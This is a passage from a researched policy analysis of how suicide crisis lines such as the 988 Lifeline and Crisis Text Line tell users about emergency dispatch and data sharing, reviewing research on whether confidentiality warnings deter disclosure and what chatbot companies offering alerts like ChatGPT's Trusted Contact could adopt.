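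The Lifeline's terms come closer to passing the timing test than the other three tests of meaningful notice, because the link is available before the person discloses anything. But few people in crisis are likely to take in a linked document. The recorded greeting would reach far more of them, but the Lifeline uses it to warn about recording, which probably matters less to a suicidal caller than a visit from the police. At 150 words a minute, a 25-word sentence about emergency services would take ten seconds, and many callers spend longer than that on hold. Avoiding delay is a good reason to keep a notice short, but it does not explain why the Lifeline leaves it out of the greeting.

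### How the policy on dispatch developed

Dispatch without consent means sending police or medical responders to a person who has not agreed to it. US crisis lines used to call it "active rescue". The first national rules grew out of a concern that counsellors were doing it too rarely. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) recounts a study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, who monitored calls to 13 crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. They heard 33 calls that involved a suicide attempt, and the centres sent emergency services in only six of them. In eight others the caller changed their mind, and in ten the counsellor took no rescue action.

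The Lifeline, then called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, issued standards for assessing suicide risk in 2007. It later issued a policy on callers at imminent risk, which Drapeau dates to December 2010 and the Lifeline's later documents date to 2011. By then the network knew that some centres sent emergency services far more often than others. In a sample of 42,242 calls from 2007, one centre had sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

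In December 2022, the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) replaced both documents. It directs counsellors to use the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe, and to dispatch help without consent only as a last resort. Centres must find out what local alternatives exist, such as mobile crisis teams, which are usually mental-health workers who travel to the person.

The current version, the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (June 2024), keeps the same rule on dispatch. The accompanying guide, the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* supplement, adds that an intervention is voluntary only if the person asked for emergency services or freely worked out the plan with the counsellor, "without coercion". A caller who gives in after hearing that the police will come anyway would not seem to meet that definition. The guide also introduces psychiatric advance directives,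 documents in which people with a mental illness record how they want to be treated in a future crisis. The policy was due for review by 27 May 2026, but no newer version appears to have replaced it.

### When counsellors must send help, and what they must say

The Lifeline considers a person at imminent risk if staff believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless somebody acts. Staff may conclude this when the person wants to die, intends to, and is able to act on that intention, but suicidal thoughts alone are not enough.

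Under the 2024 policy, counsellors must first try to calm the situation and agree on something less invasive than emergency services, such as a safety plan or a lift to hospital from a friend. If the person still cannot or will not act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must request emergency services, with or without consent. A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours and ideally approves the request beforehand. A supervisor also reviews every dispatch decision afterwards, ideally within 72 hours.

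Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 policy requires counsellors to explain these rules at the start of a conversation, or to tell a person who has refused emergency services that responders are on their way. The closest thing to such a requirement is on the review form, where supervisors check whether staff "attempted to achieve consent for emergency service intervention". A counsellor who asks for consent has to mention emergency services, so the person learns of the possibility after saying the things that led to it.

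The timing of a confidentiality notice matters because 988 counsellors ask about suicide themselves. In every conversation, they must find out whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The 988 Lifeline recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text or chat. Counsellors may ask without giving a warning first, unlike US police, who must give a suspect in custody the Miranda warning before questioning. Counsellors are there to help, and an attempt in progress may leave no time for an explanation. In the many contacts where there is time, they could explain in a sentence, before the first question, why the answer matters.

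### How often emergency services arrive without consent

The 988 Lifeline tells the public that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and that callers consent to the dispatch in more than half of those cases. Drapeau, who directs research at Vibrant, presented the data behind such figures.

| Calls covered | Number of calls | Emergency services sent | Sent without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
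| Lifeline centres that reported on imminent risk, October 2019 to September 2023 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| National back-up centres, June 2019 to September 2023 | 1,155,584 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Imminent-risk calls only, at eight centres in 2012 (Madelyn Gould and colleagues) | 491 | 43.7% | 24.6% |

The percentages in the first two rows of the last column are Drapeau's counts of involuntary dispatches divided by all the calls those centres answered. The true rates may be somewhat higher. In the first group, responders could not find the person in another 5,578 cases, and the centres did not record whether those people had consented. If none of them had, the rate would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* rounded the rate to about 1%.

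The Lifeline's claim about consent depends on whether it counts the people responders could not find. In the first group, 43% of all dispatches were voluntary, or 51% excluding those cases. At the back-up centres, 52% of all dispatches were voluntary.

There are other reasons for caution. The number of reporting centres in the first group fell from about 90 to 20 after extra payments for reporting ended, and most of the data predate the 988 number. Vibrant also has an interest in reassuring the public. In May 2026 SAMHSA chose it to run the network for another five years under a $255 million award (Open Minds, *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health*, 2026). Even so, Drapeau published figures that partly undercut the Lifeline's own claim and told CBS News the numbers "may not be perfect".

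If the 0.8% rate held for the 15.8 million calls since July 2022, about 130,000 of them would have led to dispatch without consent. The rate is closer to one in four for imminent-risk calls, such as those from people who tell a counsellor that they intend to die tonight. An honest notice would therefore need to explain what raises the chance of a dispatch, because the overall rate would mislead the callers most likely to experience one.

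It would also correct exaggerated fears. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, which Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement to them, and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. CBS News put the share who worried about either outcome at around one in five, possibly because it counted only the stronger answers. By either figure, fear of a dispatch is far more common than a dispatch. Some people who avoid the line might use it if they knew that most callers who simply talk about suicidal thoughts will never see a police officer.

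### The Lifeline's reasons for acting without consent

988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) gives three reasons for intervening. People at risk of suicide are usually ambivalent about dying, and calling a suicide prevention service seems to show that ambivalence. Acute distress can narrow a person's thinking until they no longer see other ways to relieve the pain, which psychologists call cognitive constriction. Psychosis, drugs or alcohol may further impair their decisions.

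The argument is strongest for a caller who has already attempted suicide and is losing consciousness, because that person may be unable to express any choice and a wrong decision to wait cannot be undone. Counsellors still reach agreement with some callers who have an attempt in progress. In the calls of this kind that Gould and colleagues studied in 2012, 30% of callers accepted emergency services, while the centres sent help without the caller's cooperation in 48% of calls.

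The argument is weaker for a caller who is suicidal but coherent. Calling a prevention line may well show ambivalence about dying, but it doesn't show that the caller would accept a police visit, especially if they didn't know one was possible. Distress also affects people differently, and neither a suicidal statement nor drinking proves that someone lacks decision-making capacity. The Lifeline defines imminent risk by how likely the person is to die soon, so a counsellor can override a refusal without finding that the person lacked the capacity to refuse.

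The Lifeline acknowledges that sending police to prevent a suicide is of questionable value. It requires counsellors to be trained on the danger of police violence, particularly for people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and disabled people. Counsellors must also learn that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, leave a person with bills and lost wages, and discourage them from seeking help again. A young person whose family does not know they are gay may face new danger at home after police visit.

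This information is in a document that explains the Lifeline's policy, and callers don't hear it. The three reasons justify sending help to some people who refuse it, but not keeping that possibility from everyone else. If anything, cognitive constriction is a reason to tell callers simply that help may be sent even if they refuse it, since a caller with narrowed thinking is unlikely to work that out alone.

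### The case against dispatch without consent

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support phone line run by and for transgender people, does not send emergency services without the caller's consent. It helped fund *The Problem with 988* (2024), by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, the most detailed critique of the 988 system. They argue that hotlines should stop sending emergency services without consent, and that people cannot give informed consent to a conversation until they know about this practice.

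One study surveyed 210 people and interviewed 26 who had lived through a mental-health crisis. About 70% of those surveyed thought hotlines should always be open about their use of emergency responders, and a similar share thought hotlines should always tell callers when they have sent responders. Of the 75 people who were unlikely to contact a hotline again, 66 wanted to avoid emergency responders and 60 wanted to avoid a psychiatric hospital.

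The interviews help explain why not telling callers the terms is a problem even if the terms are accurate. One person had wondered whether counsellors could locate them, but did not ask because asking might have seemed "incriminating". Someone who fears a dispatch may think that asking about it will trigger one, so a service that waits for callers to ask will fail to inform some of the people who most want to know.

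The sample does not represent 988 callers. Half of the people surveyed were transgender and nearly three-quarters had a non-physical disability, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. Trans Lifeline also has a stake in the result, because a line that rejects the 988 network's policy on dispatch cannot join the network and share in the federal money. The survey is good evidence that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police, but it does not show how many.

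The critics' use of statistics is less convincing. Leigh and colleagues suggest that the Lifeline understates its dispatches, and cite a survey in which state crisis lines sent law enforcement on an average of 3.6% of calls. But the survey included lines outside the 988 network, and a few states with high rates raised the average. The median was 2.0%. The critics' complaint about secrecy is better supported. Two years after their first request under the Freedom of Information Act, SAMHSA sent a partial reply with no data on emergency interventions. Drapeau conceded to CBS News that "we haven't been this transparent in the past".

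Some of their criticism of the terms is now out of date. When they wrote, chat users ticked a box to accept terms under which the Lifeline could disclose personal information to the authorities "at our sole discretion". The terms did not explain what might lead to a disclosure. The August 2026 version does, which is an improvement for anyone who opens it, but the Lifeline still relies mostly on the link to inform users.

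Leigh and colleagues want every conversation to begin with an explicit warning about interventions. They also want counsellors to describe the possible benefits and harms and explain how they judge imminent risk. A full explanation could take several minutes, and their interviewees already disliked having to get through the safety questions before they could talk. One objected to people being "consistently road-blocked" from discussing what they had called about. It would be better to open with a one-sentence warning and give more detail to anyone who asks, so that callers are warned but can start talking sooner.

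Some critics object to dispatch without consent itself, so no wording of a notice would satisfy them. When the Lifeline introduced its new policy, Emily Krebs, who studies suicide at Fordham University, welcomed the attention to alternatives but told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that "as long as involuntary hospitalization is on the table, suicide hotlines remain unsafe". Krebs also worked on *The Problem with 988*, so its criticism and hers are not independent. A clear notice would still help people who share her objection, because they would know to look for another line.

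### Crisis Text Line and consent by text message

Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit that supports people by text message, sent new texters a link to its terms and treated those who kept texting as having agreed, even if they were in crisis. The terms allowed it to share data from the conversations.

One recipient was Loris.ai, a for-profit company that made software to guide customer-service staff. Crisis Text Line's chief executive had founded Loris and ran both for a time. According to Leigh and colleagues, an insider exposed the arrangement in 2021. It became widely known in January 2022, when Politico reported on it. Leigh and colleagues, who are hostile to Crisis Text Line, write that it sold the data. Crisis Text Line maintained that it had shared only anonymised data, and its general counsel stated that every texter had given informed consent.

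The organisation stopped sharing data with Loris within days of the report. danah boyd, a technology researcher and long-standing board member who had supported the arrangement, published her own account at the time and concluded that she had been wrong to support it.

The general counsel's claim fails on almost every requirement of meaningful notice. The link came early, but someone texting because they want to die is unlikely to read a long legal document first. Even a careful reader would probably not have guessed that a conversation about suicide might help a company improve its customer service. Anyone who did not accept had to go without the help they had asked for.

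The case also shows the difference between two kinds of data sharing that terms of service often combine. A counsellor who calls an ambulance does so for the texter's sake and may need to act within minutes, so a service can reasonably start with a very short notice about emergencies. Commercial use of the data is not urgent and does not help the texter that night, so the organisation could have asked for permission a week later, when the person was calmer, and left out the data of anyone who did not reply.

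People may object to how others use their words even when names have been removed and nobody can trace who said them. Leigh and colleagues note that no US federal law explicitly prohibits hotlines from selling or sharing users' data. SAMHSA states that Vibrant does not sell Lifeline data.

Sharing data with researchers raises a milder version of the same problem. *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* reports that Talk Suicide Canada, the national line that preceded Canada's 988 service, could share calls and texts with researchers after removing identifying details. An ethics board had to approve each use, and the purpose was to improve crisis support. These safeguards were much better than those Crisis Text Line's texters had, but the permission still came from terms of service that few callers are likely to have read.

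### Other ways to tell people

Childline publishes a promise of conditional confidentiality, meaning privacy with stated limits, for the children who use its helpline. It lists the exceptions, including a threat to somebody's life, and tells children that counsellors will try to talk to them before contacting anyone else. That commitment may matter as much to a child as the list of exceptions, because they would usually hear about a disclosure from the counsellor and have a chance to influence it. Neither the 988 policy nor the published procedures for OpenAI's and Meta's parent alerts include it. Childline's promise works as notice only if a child finds it on the website or hears it from a counsellor.

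Canada's 988 line opened on 30 November 2023. According to a 2024 opinion article, its terms state that it may trace people, but it does not tell callers this directly. The US 988 line takes the same approach. Because the two services are funded and managed separately, this suggests a shared assumption that a spoken warning would do more harm than good. Neither service's choice shows whether warnings stop people from disclosing, which is a question for research.

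Trans Lifeline can use a much simpler notice, telling callers that it won't send anyone unless they agree. A frightened or drunk person can understand that more easily than a list of exceptions, and it lets them talk about suicide without weighing each word. The policy is worse for a caller who refuses help and then loses consciousness, or who would later have been grateful for it. Without a study comparing callers' outcomes under the two policies, nobody can say which saves more lives. Comparing the notices does show that each exception makes a notice harder to explain.

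State laws may require staff on lines for victims of abuse to report what a child tells them. RAINN, which runs the US National Sexual Assault Hotline, has told visitors to its website that most states require local staff to contact the authorities in certain situations, such as when a child is in danger. A report usually needs some way to identify the child, so a counsellor can warn a 14-year-old about reporting before asking for a name, school or address. The child can then talk about what happened while deciding whether to give those details.

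That design gives the child a usable choice when it matters, and it takes the counsellor only one sentence. It works less well for a suicidal caller to 988, because the counsellor can already see their phone number. A service would also mislead a child by saying that withholding their name guaranteed anonymity when the police could trace the device.

### What a chatbot company could adopt

The lesson from crisis lines that transfers most directly to chatbots is that a short statement can go where the person is already waiting or reading, and a fuller one behind a link or in the answer to a question. Before asking whether a user is thinking about suicide, a chatbot could also explain who might learn of the answer, as a counsellor could. Anything unrelated to the user's safety, such as the use of conversations to train a commercial product, can wait for a separate request.

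Chatbot companies have less excuse than crisis lines for waiting until the first minutes of a crisis to explain that they may alert someone. Many of their users have had accounts for months, and the companies could have told them on a calm day. The companies also have more to explain, because a student who has used a chatbot for essays has no reason to expect that it could contact a parent. A person who calls a suicide prevention line knows what the service is for and might guess that it sometimes sends help.

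A human counsellor can adapt to the caller in ways that a fixed notice can't. They can hear that a caller is sobbing and wait two minutes before mentioning confidentiality, or skip the subject because an attempt is in progress. They can notice that the caller has misunderstood and try again in other words. If a caller is afraid of the police, the counsellor can suggest a friend or a mobile crisis team, so discussing the limits of confidentiality becomes part of planning for the caller's safety. When a reviewer alerts a parent after a chat has ended, the user can't negotiate the response in this way.

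Counsellors are also inconsistent. In the 2007 sample, the centre with the highest dispatch rate sent emergency services about 19 times as often as the one with the lowest, and callers had no way of knowing which centre had answered. If 988 counsellors had to explain confidentiality, some would probably do it well, and others would rush it or forget. Software can show every user the same sentence and keep it on the screen for later, but any mistake in that sentence would also reach everyone, so the company has to check the wording against what its reviewers do.

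Unlike a recorded greeting, a chatbot can answer questions about the notice, though not always as well as a counsellor. It has an advantage with people like the interviewee who was afraid to ask, because some users find it easier to question a program than a person. But ChatGPT first told NPR's tester that it couldn't see a general feature like Trusted Contact. A counsellor who gave a caller a similar answer about emergency services would need retraining. To answer reliably, the chatbot would need current facts about the user's own account, including whether a parent or contact is linked to it and whether the company can call the police.

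## Whether a warning stops people from disclosing

A company might worry that a clear warning on its chatbot does harm. Suppose a 17-year-old is about to type that she has been planning her suicide. If the chatbot first explains that her father may receive an alert, she can decide whether to go on, but she may close the app, and then nobody learns that she is in danger. If the chatbot says only that the company "takes safety seriously", she will probably keep typing, and her father may reach her in time. But the company will then have obtained a disclosure she would have withheld had she understood that he might be alerted.

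This dilemma exists only to the extent that clear warnings make people disclose less. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether they do, but almost never with people in crisis. In many experiments, participants imagined talking to a doctor or therapist and rated how much they would reveal. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked people about their own lives and recorded what they held back.

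### What people say they would disclose

Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California. Each pupil heard one version, chosen at random, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

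When the doctor did not mention confidentiality, 39% of pupils were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise of confidentiality. The promises had a larger effect on whether pupils would seek care in future, raising the share from 53% to 67%.

Fewer pupils would have gone back to the doctor after the promise with exceptions (62%) than after the complete promise (72%). But a chatbot company that sends alerts can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, so it has to choose between a promise with exceptions and saying nothing about confidentiality. When the doctor said nothing about it, 53% would have gone back. That 62% to 53% gap may be due to chance, since a simple test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, and researchers usually look for less than 0.05. The doctor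 in the recording offered reassurance along with the exceptions. A bare warning such as "we may contact your parents" offers none, and might do worse than saying nothing.

Later work with young people suggests the same. According to *A Matter of Trust*, a paper on confidentiality in the treatment of minors, even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive topics with mental-health professionals. Young patients tend to know that confidentiality has limits but not which topics a doctor may pass on to their parents. The paper also cites a finding by Zucker and colleagues that most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental-health provider.

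Teenagers may overstate how likely they are to forgo care over confidentiality. In one survey, 25% of adolescents said they would forgo care if they thought their parents might find out. In a different survey of 2,224 high school students, 8% said they had gone without care because they feared their parents would find out. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason to treat questionnaires about hypothetical doctors with some caution.

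Adults also say that exceptions to confidentiality would make them more guarded. Nowell and Spruill (1993), in *If Its Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed*, gave people different descriptions of confidentiality in therapy and asked how much they would disclose. Those offered absolute confidentiality were more willing to disclose than those told of any limits. People who read a detailed account of the limits were no less willing than those who read a brief, general one.

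The second result undermines the half of the dilemma that favours a vague notice, since in this survey it put people off as much as a clear one did. If mentioning any exception is enough to deter people, a vague notice deprives users of an informed choice without benefiting the company. However, the survey measured only stated willingness, and it may have included too few people to detect a difference between the two notices.

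People's willingness to disclose also depends on who will receive the information. In *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose* (1998), Kremer and Gesten compared the usual limits on a therapist's confidentiality with the reporting that US insurers required before paying for treatment. Both clients and potential clients were less willing to disclose when insurers would receive the information. A warning that mentions only emergencies may therefore put off fewer people than one that also mentions reviewers, vendors and product development.

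*Confidentiality* (1984), by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, Kapen and colleagues, reports a similar ranking among 58 psychiatric outpatients. Only 5% objected to their therapist consulting another therapist without permission, but 39% objected to disclosure to family members, 43% to courts and 76% to employers. Most seemed to care less about secrecy itself than about who might use the information against them.

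### What people disclosed when researchers asked

Therapists are reluctant to vary what they promise real clients about confidentiality, because doing so might harm the treatment. According to *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure*, a thesis on early adolescents, researchers therefore rely on analogue experiments, in which volunteers take part in something that resembles therapy. Several appear in Thwing (1984), *The Effect of Differential Levels of Assumed Confidentiality on Amount of Self-Disclosure*.

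In 1980 Woods and McNamara asked 60 undergraduates 20 questions of varying intimacy. They told some students that their answers would be confidential, told others that their answers might not be, and told the rest nothing about confidentiality. The students warned that their answers might not be confidential gave less intimate answers than either of the other groups.

Similar experiments had weaker results. Kobocow, McGuire and Blau (1983) read 74 true-or-false statements aloud to 90 seventh and eighth graders, usually aged 12 to 14, and found only weak evidence that promising confidentiality increases disclosure. Graves (1982) found a tendency in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Muehleman and colleagues (1985) told volunteers about the limits of confidentiality, their rights and the risks of therapy, and found little sign that this information inhibited them.

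The groups who received no instructions are especially relevant to chatbots. In Woods and McNamara's experiment, they disclosed about as much as the students who had been promised confidentiality. Many of Kobocow's pupils later "remembered" a promise that nobody had made. Appelbaum and colleagues describe a similar result from Shuman and Weiner's survey of 121 adult education students. These students would not have considered confidentiality when deciding what to tell a therapist unless warned that it might be absent, but after a warning they would have disclosed much less about sensitive subjects.

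People may therefore confide in a service that says nothing about confidentiality because they assume that their disclosures will stay private. Ford's pupils, however, trusted the doctor who said nothing about confidentiality less than the ones who promised it. Perhaps teenagers expect doctors to talk to parents, whereas students in a psychology experiment expect privacy. Chatbot users could be closer to the students, because several of those whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed assumed that health privacy law covered their chats. If so, an honest warning would reduce disclosure among people who would have disclosed only because they wrongly believed that nobody else would find out.

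*Effects of Confidentiality Limitations on the Psychotherapeutic Process* (Roback and Shelton, 1995) reviewed the research and concluded that the inhibition found in volunteers did not hold up among people actually in therapy. But Taube and Elwork (1990), who studied patients, found that disclosure depended heavily on how much a patient knew about confidentiality law and how much the legal limits mattered in that patient's own life. *Confidentiality of Mental Health Information*, a chapter of a US government report, describes their results and also cites Roback and Shelton's qualification that people who faced serious legal or social consequences did disclose less once they knew that a therapist would have to report certain things.

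These findings are compatible if the effect of a warning depends on what the person has to lose. A patient with insomnia can hear that therapists report child abuse and keep talking, while a parent who has hit a child may stop. An average over all patients would barely reflect the parent's silence. A notice about suicide alerts would probably work the same way. Most chatbot users could read it without changing what they disclose, but it would matter a great deal to a suicidal user who feared the police, a hospital or a parent.

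Some of the most direct evidence on disclosing suicidal thoughts comes from the National Guard, a part-time reserve force of the US military. Anestis and Green (2015), in *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, asked 789 members about current suicidal thoughts on two measures. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental-health professionals, and that nobody would report their answers to the other. On the private measure, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the reportable one.

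The difference of 3.4 percentage points understates how many soldiers answered the two measures differently. Of the about 74 soldiers who admitted suicidal thoughts privately, 61.5% (about 45) denied them on the measure that could lead to a referral.

Fear of a referral cannot explain all of this. Among the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts on the reportable measure, 39% denied them on the private one, evidently for other reasons. The researchers also did not balance the order of the two measures, which may have affected the answers, and soldiers have particular worries about their careers. Even so, a substantial number of people hid their own suicidal thoughts when they knew what might follow from disclosing them.

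### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent mentioned practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Fewer mentioned embarrassment or the therapist's emotional reaction. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of being hospitalized were reduced or controlled.

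Blanchard and Farber concluded that therapists should explain clearly what would lead to hospitalisation in the client's own situation. This could help clients who wrongly believe that any mention of suicide will have them admitted. It could equally confirm the fears of a client who does have a plan, and some clients wanted the threat of hospitalisation reduced, not just explained better. But all 66 clients were already hiding suicidal thoughts, and their idea of the threat came from their own imagination or experience, so avoiding the subject would not have protected disclosure in their case.

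People give similar reasons on social media. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of about 90 TikTok videos, found that 34% presented disclosure as leading to punishment, usually a stay in hospital. About 9% concerned parents knowing about symptoms, and only 3% concerned a lack of confidentiality between patient and therapist. People who post publicly about their concealment are an unusual group, and the percentages describe videos, not patients. Still, they suggest that people fear what a listener will do more than they fear someone else knowing. Young people who conceal self-harm from professionals commonly fear that a parent will be told, that the parent will worry, or that they will end up in hospital.

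Some of these fears are exaggerated. In a study by Lindenthal and Thomas that Appelbaum and colleagues review, 76 psychotherapy patients significantly overestimated how often psychiatrists would break confidentiality in particular situations. Twenty-two percent had held back from seeking therapy because they feared disclosure, although only 9% knew of an actual case. Telling such people the actual limits of confidentiality might lead them to disclose more, as it might for callers who overestimate the chance that 988 will send the police. The effect of a warning therefore depends partly on what the person already believed, since it may reassure someone who expected the police but silence someone who assumed complete privacy.

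People can also disclose only part of the truth. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* examined patients who hid serious dangers, including suicidality, from clinicians. Its survey data could not distinguish a patient who denied suicidal thoughts from one who was planning suicide but described the thoughts as mild. Partial disclosure might be common after a chatbot gives a warning. A user could talk about despair for an hour, leave out the detail that would trigger an alert, and still get some benefit from the conversation. A researcher who counted only explicit statements about suicide would record that user as having disclosed nothing.

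### The evidence from chatbots

Little chatbot research tests a warning about alerts. In *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a student thesis by Gautam (2025) at Delft University of Technology, 26 people aged 16 to 25 used a voice-based mental-health chatbot. Half of them first heard a summary of a privacy policy adapted from that of Woebot, another mental-health chatbot. Participants then rated how willing they would be to answer questions about their interests, relationships and work or studies, but did not answer them.

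Average willingness to answer questions was 3.62 out of 5 in the group that heard the policy and 3.48 in the group that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.594). Gautam had calculated that he needed 204 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but he had only 26. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.7. The policy also did not significantly improve participants' understanding of privacy, so the experiment could hardly test whether understanding changes disclosure. People were less willing to answer more sensitive questions, but none of the questions was about suicide.

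A larger experiment measured what people actually typed. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which they chose as a sensitive subject. One group could not edit the transcript. A second group could edit it freely at the end, and a third could edit it with software that highlighted names, places and other identifying details and suggested replacements. Both editing groups knew beforehand that they could edit.

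Participants often revealed more than the questions required. The group with software help removed significantly more identifying details, and their answers stayed about as relevant and clear as the others'. Free editing was less reliable because some people used it to add personal information. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control of their privacy, although the group with software help did more to protect it. This is another reason to trust observed behaviour over questionnaires.

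The experiment shows that people can protect themselves without abandoning a conversation if the software points out what is at stake. It is much weaker evidence about crisis alerts, because removing a name from a research transcript is different from hiding a suicide plan, and users cannot take back a message once a parent has heard about it. Li and colleagues also gave people a chance to revise afterwards instead of warning them beforehand.

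The evidence that a clear explanation might itself feel supportive comes from interviews. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 of them, six users of chatbots for mental-health support and ten mental-health professionals. They asked about refusals, when a chatbot declines to continue or steers the user elsewhere. Both groups wanted the chatbot to explain its limits before a refusal happened. One user wanted something "as close as informed consent", and another said, "I consider supporting information to be another word for care."

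A third user had been chatting about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot told him, without explanation, to see a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side, and began to wonder what "they're gonna use the information for". An unexplained change of tone may therefore lead users to suspect surveillance even where there is none, and to become guarded without any warning.

Only a few people gave these views, and they mostly discussed limits on what a chatbot can do. "I can't give medical advice" is much less threatening than "we may tell your mother". One of the professionals did compare these limits to the warning she gives all her patients, that she must act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. But a therapist can say this warmly to someone she will see again next week, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether users would welcome the same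 words from software.

### Whether fewer disclosures mean worse outcomes

A warning that reduces disclosure does not necessarily leave people worse off, because disclosure can do harm as well as good. The conversation itself may help the person, and the company may escalate the disclosure to someone who can act. But the alert could go to someone dangerous, or it could destroy the user's trust.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 users would disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that doesn't warn them it may alert someone. If a clear warning reduced disclosures in the same proportion as in the National Guard study, about 640 would still disclose. If the company escalated one disclosure in ten (an invented figure), it would send 100 alerts without the warning and 64 with it. Omitting the warning would therefore lead to 36 more alerts, but all 100 people concerned would be taken by surprise.

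If we consider only the alerts, giving no warning does more good when the average benefit of each extra alert is more than about 2.8 times the average harm of a surprise (100 divided by 36). An alert that saves a life easily passes that threshold, while one that leads to a shouting match and a confiscated phone does not. Even one life saved among the 36 could outweigh a great deal of anger and lost trust. The warning also keeps another 324 users from mentioning suicide to a chatbot that would never have reported them, and they may miss some comfort or a referral to a crisis line.

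The calculation assumes that people who stop talking are in no more danger than those who continue. The loss is more serious than 36 ordinary missed alerts if the people with the most definite plans are also the quickest to stop, and less serious if those who stop are mainly people with vague thoughts and an exaggerated fear of hospital. The National Guard study does not show which is closer to the truth.

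Nobody has good figures on how much it helps to alert a parent or the emergency services either. People who oppose warning users therefore have to assume that alerts help enough to justify obtaining a disclosure under a false impression of confidentiality. That assumption is more plausible for a suicide attempt in progress than for an ambiguous remark.

There is slightly more evidence about the harm of unexpected disclosures, though most of it is also hypothetical. In the study by Appelbaum and colleagues, 57% of the 54 outpatients who answered the question expected an unauthorised disclosure by their therapist to damage the relationship, and another 15% thought it might, depending on the circumstances. In an earlier study of 30 psychiatric inpatients by the same group, 17% said they would leave treatment. These patients had been confident that their therapists would protect their privacy,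 and only 10% of the outpatients had ever worried that a therapist might talk about them without permission.

There is less research on people who believed that a therapist had already broken their confidence. In *The Adult Clients Conception Of Confidentiality In The Therapeutic Relationship*, McGuire and Blau (1985) found that outpatients who perceived a past or current violation scored significantly lower on their confidentiality questionnaire than those who did not. Thwing describes a study by Messenger and McGuire in which children who felt that a counsellor had compromised their privacy valued the counselling relationship less. Neither result proves that the breach caused the difference, since people who already distrusted their therapist may have been quicker to perceive one. The researchers also did not follow people for years to see whether they sought help again.

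That last outcome matters most for suicidal users, who may have more than one crisis. If a teenager learns from her angry father that the chatbot reported her, the report has helped her for one night at best. If she concludes that every helpline, doctor and app will do the same, she may tell nobody the next time, leaving nothing for a monitoring system to detect. A teenager who stays silent tonight because of a warning has also told nobody, but she has not learned to expect deception when she seeks help, and she may still speak to a friend or return to the chatbot tomorrow. How often each of these things happens is unknown. A company that counted only the alerts it sent would immediately see the benefit of giving no warning, but would miss the users who later stopped disclosing.

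A company might be able to warn people that it may share their information, and still keep them, if they can refuse the sharing and go on using the service. An old study of records at a community mental health centre, which Appelbaum and colleagues review, suggests this. When staff simply asked patients to release information to state agencies, every patient agreed. When staff gave 363 patients an explicit option to refuse, 65% refused, and Appelbaum and colleagues saw no sign that the request would have deterred patients from seeking care. However, the threat to privacy was mild, and a service that fears for someone's life may be unwilling to let them opt out of everything.

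## Giving notice at the point of disclosure

Adults who have switched on ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can already receive a notice during a conversation. If software detects a serious concern, OpenAI tells the user that it may alert their chosen contact, and staff then decide whether to do so. OpenAI has not published figures on how well this works, but its description of the procedure is detailed enough to show where such notice can fail.

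### Choosing a contact before the crisis

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can name one other adult as a trusted contact in the app's settings. The feature turns on only if that person accepts an invitation, which explains the role, within a week. The current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, limits the feature to personal accounts in most countries and excludes the shared workspaces that employers and universities use. If a student names her sister on her personal account but types something desperate into her university account, OpenAI has no contact to alert.

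Naming a contact is also a form of early notice. The user picks the person, and OpenAI recommends talking to them before sending the invitation. Someone who does this knows much more about a possible alert than someone who pressed "Continue" above a link to the terms. But they may forget, or the relationship may change, and a boyfriend they named could be the cause of a crisis months later.

### From a cue to a flag

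The sequence starts when the user types something that suggests danger. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT's training covers indirect cues and signs that emerge over time, as well as explicit statements. Sometimes there is no time for an earlier notice, because a person may open the app and describe a plan in their first sentence. Some cues never appear because the user presents the problem as a friend's. The feature does not work in voice mode.

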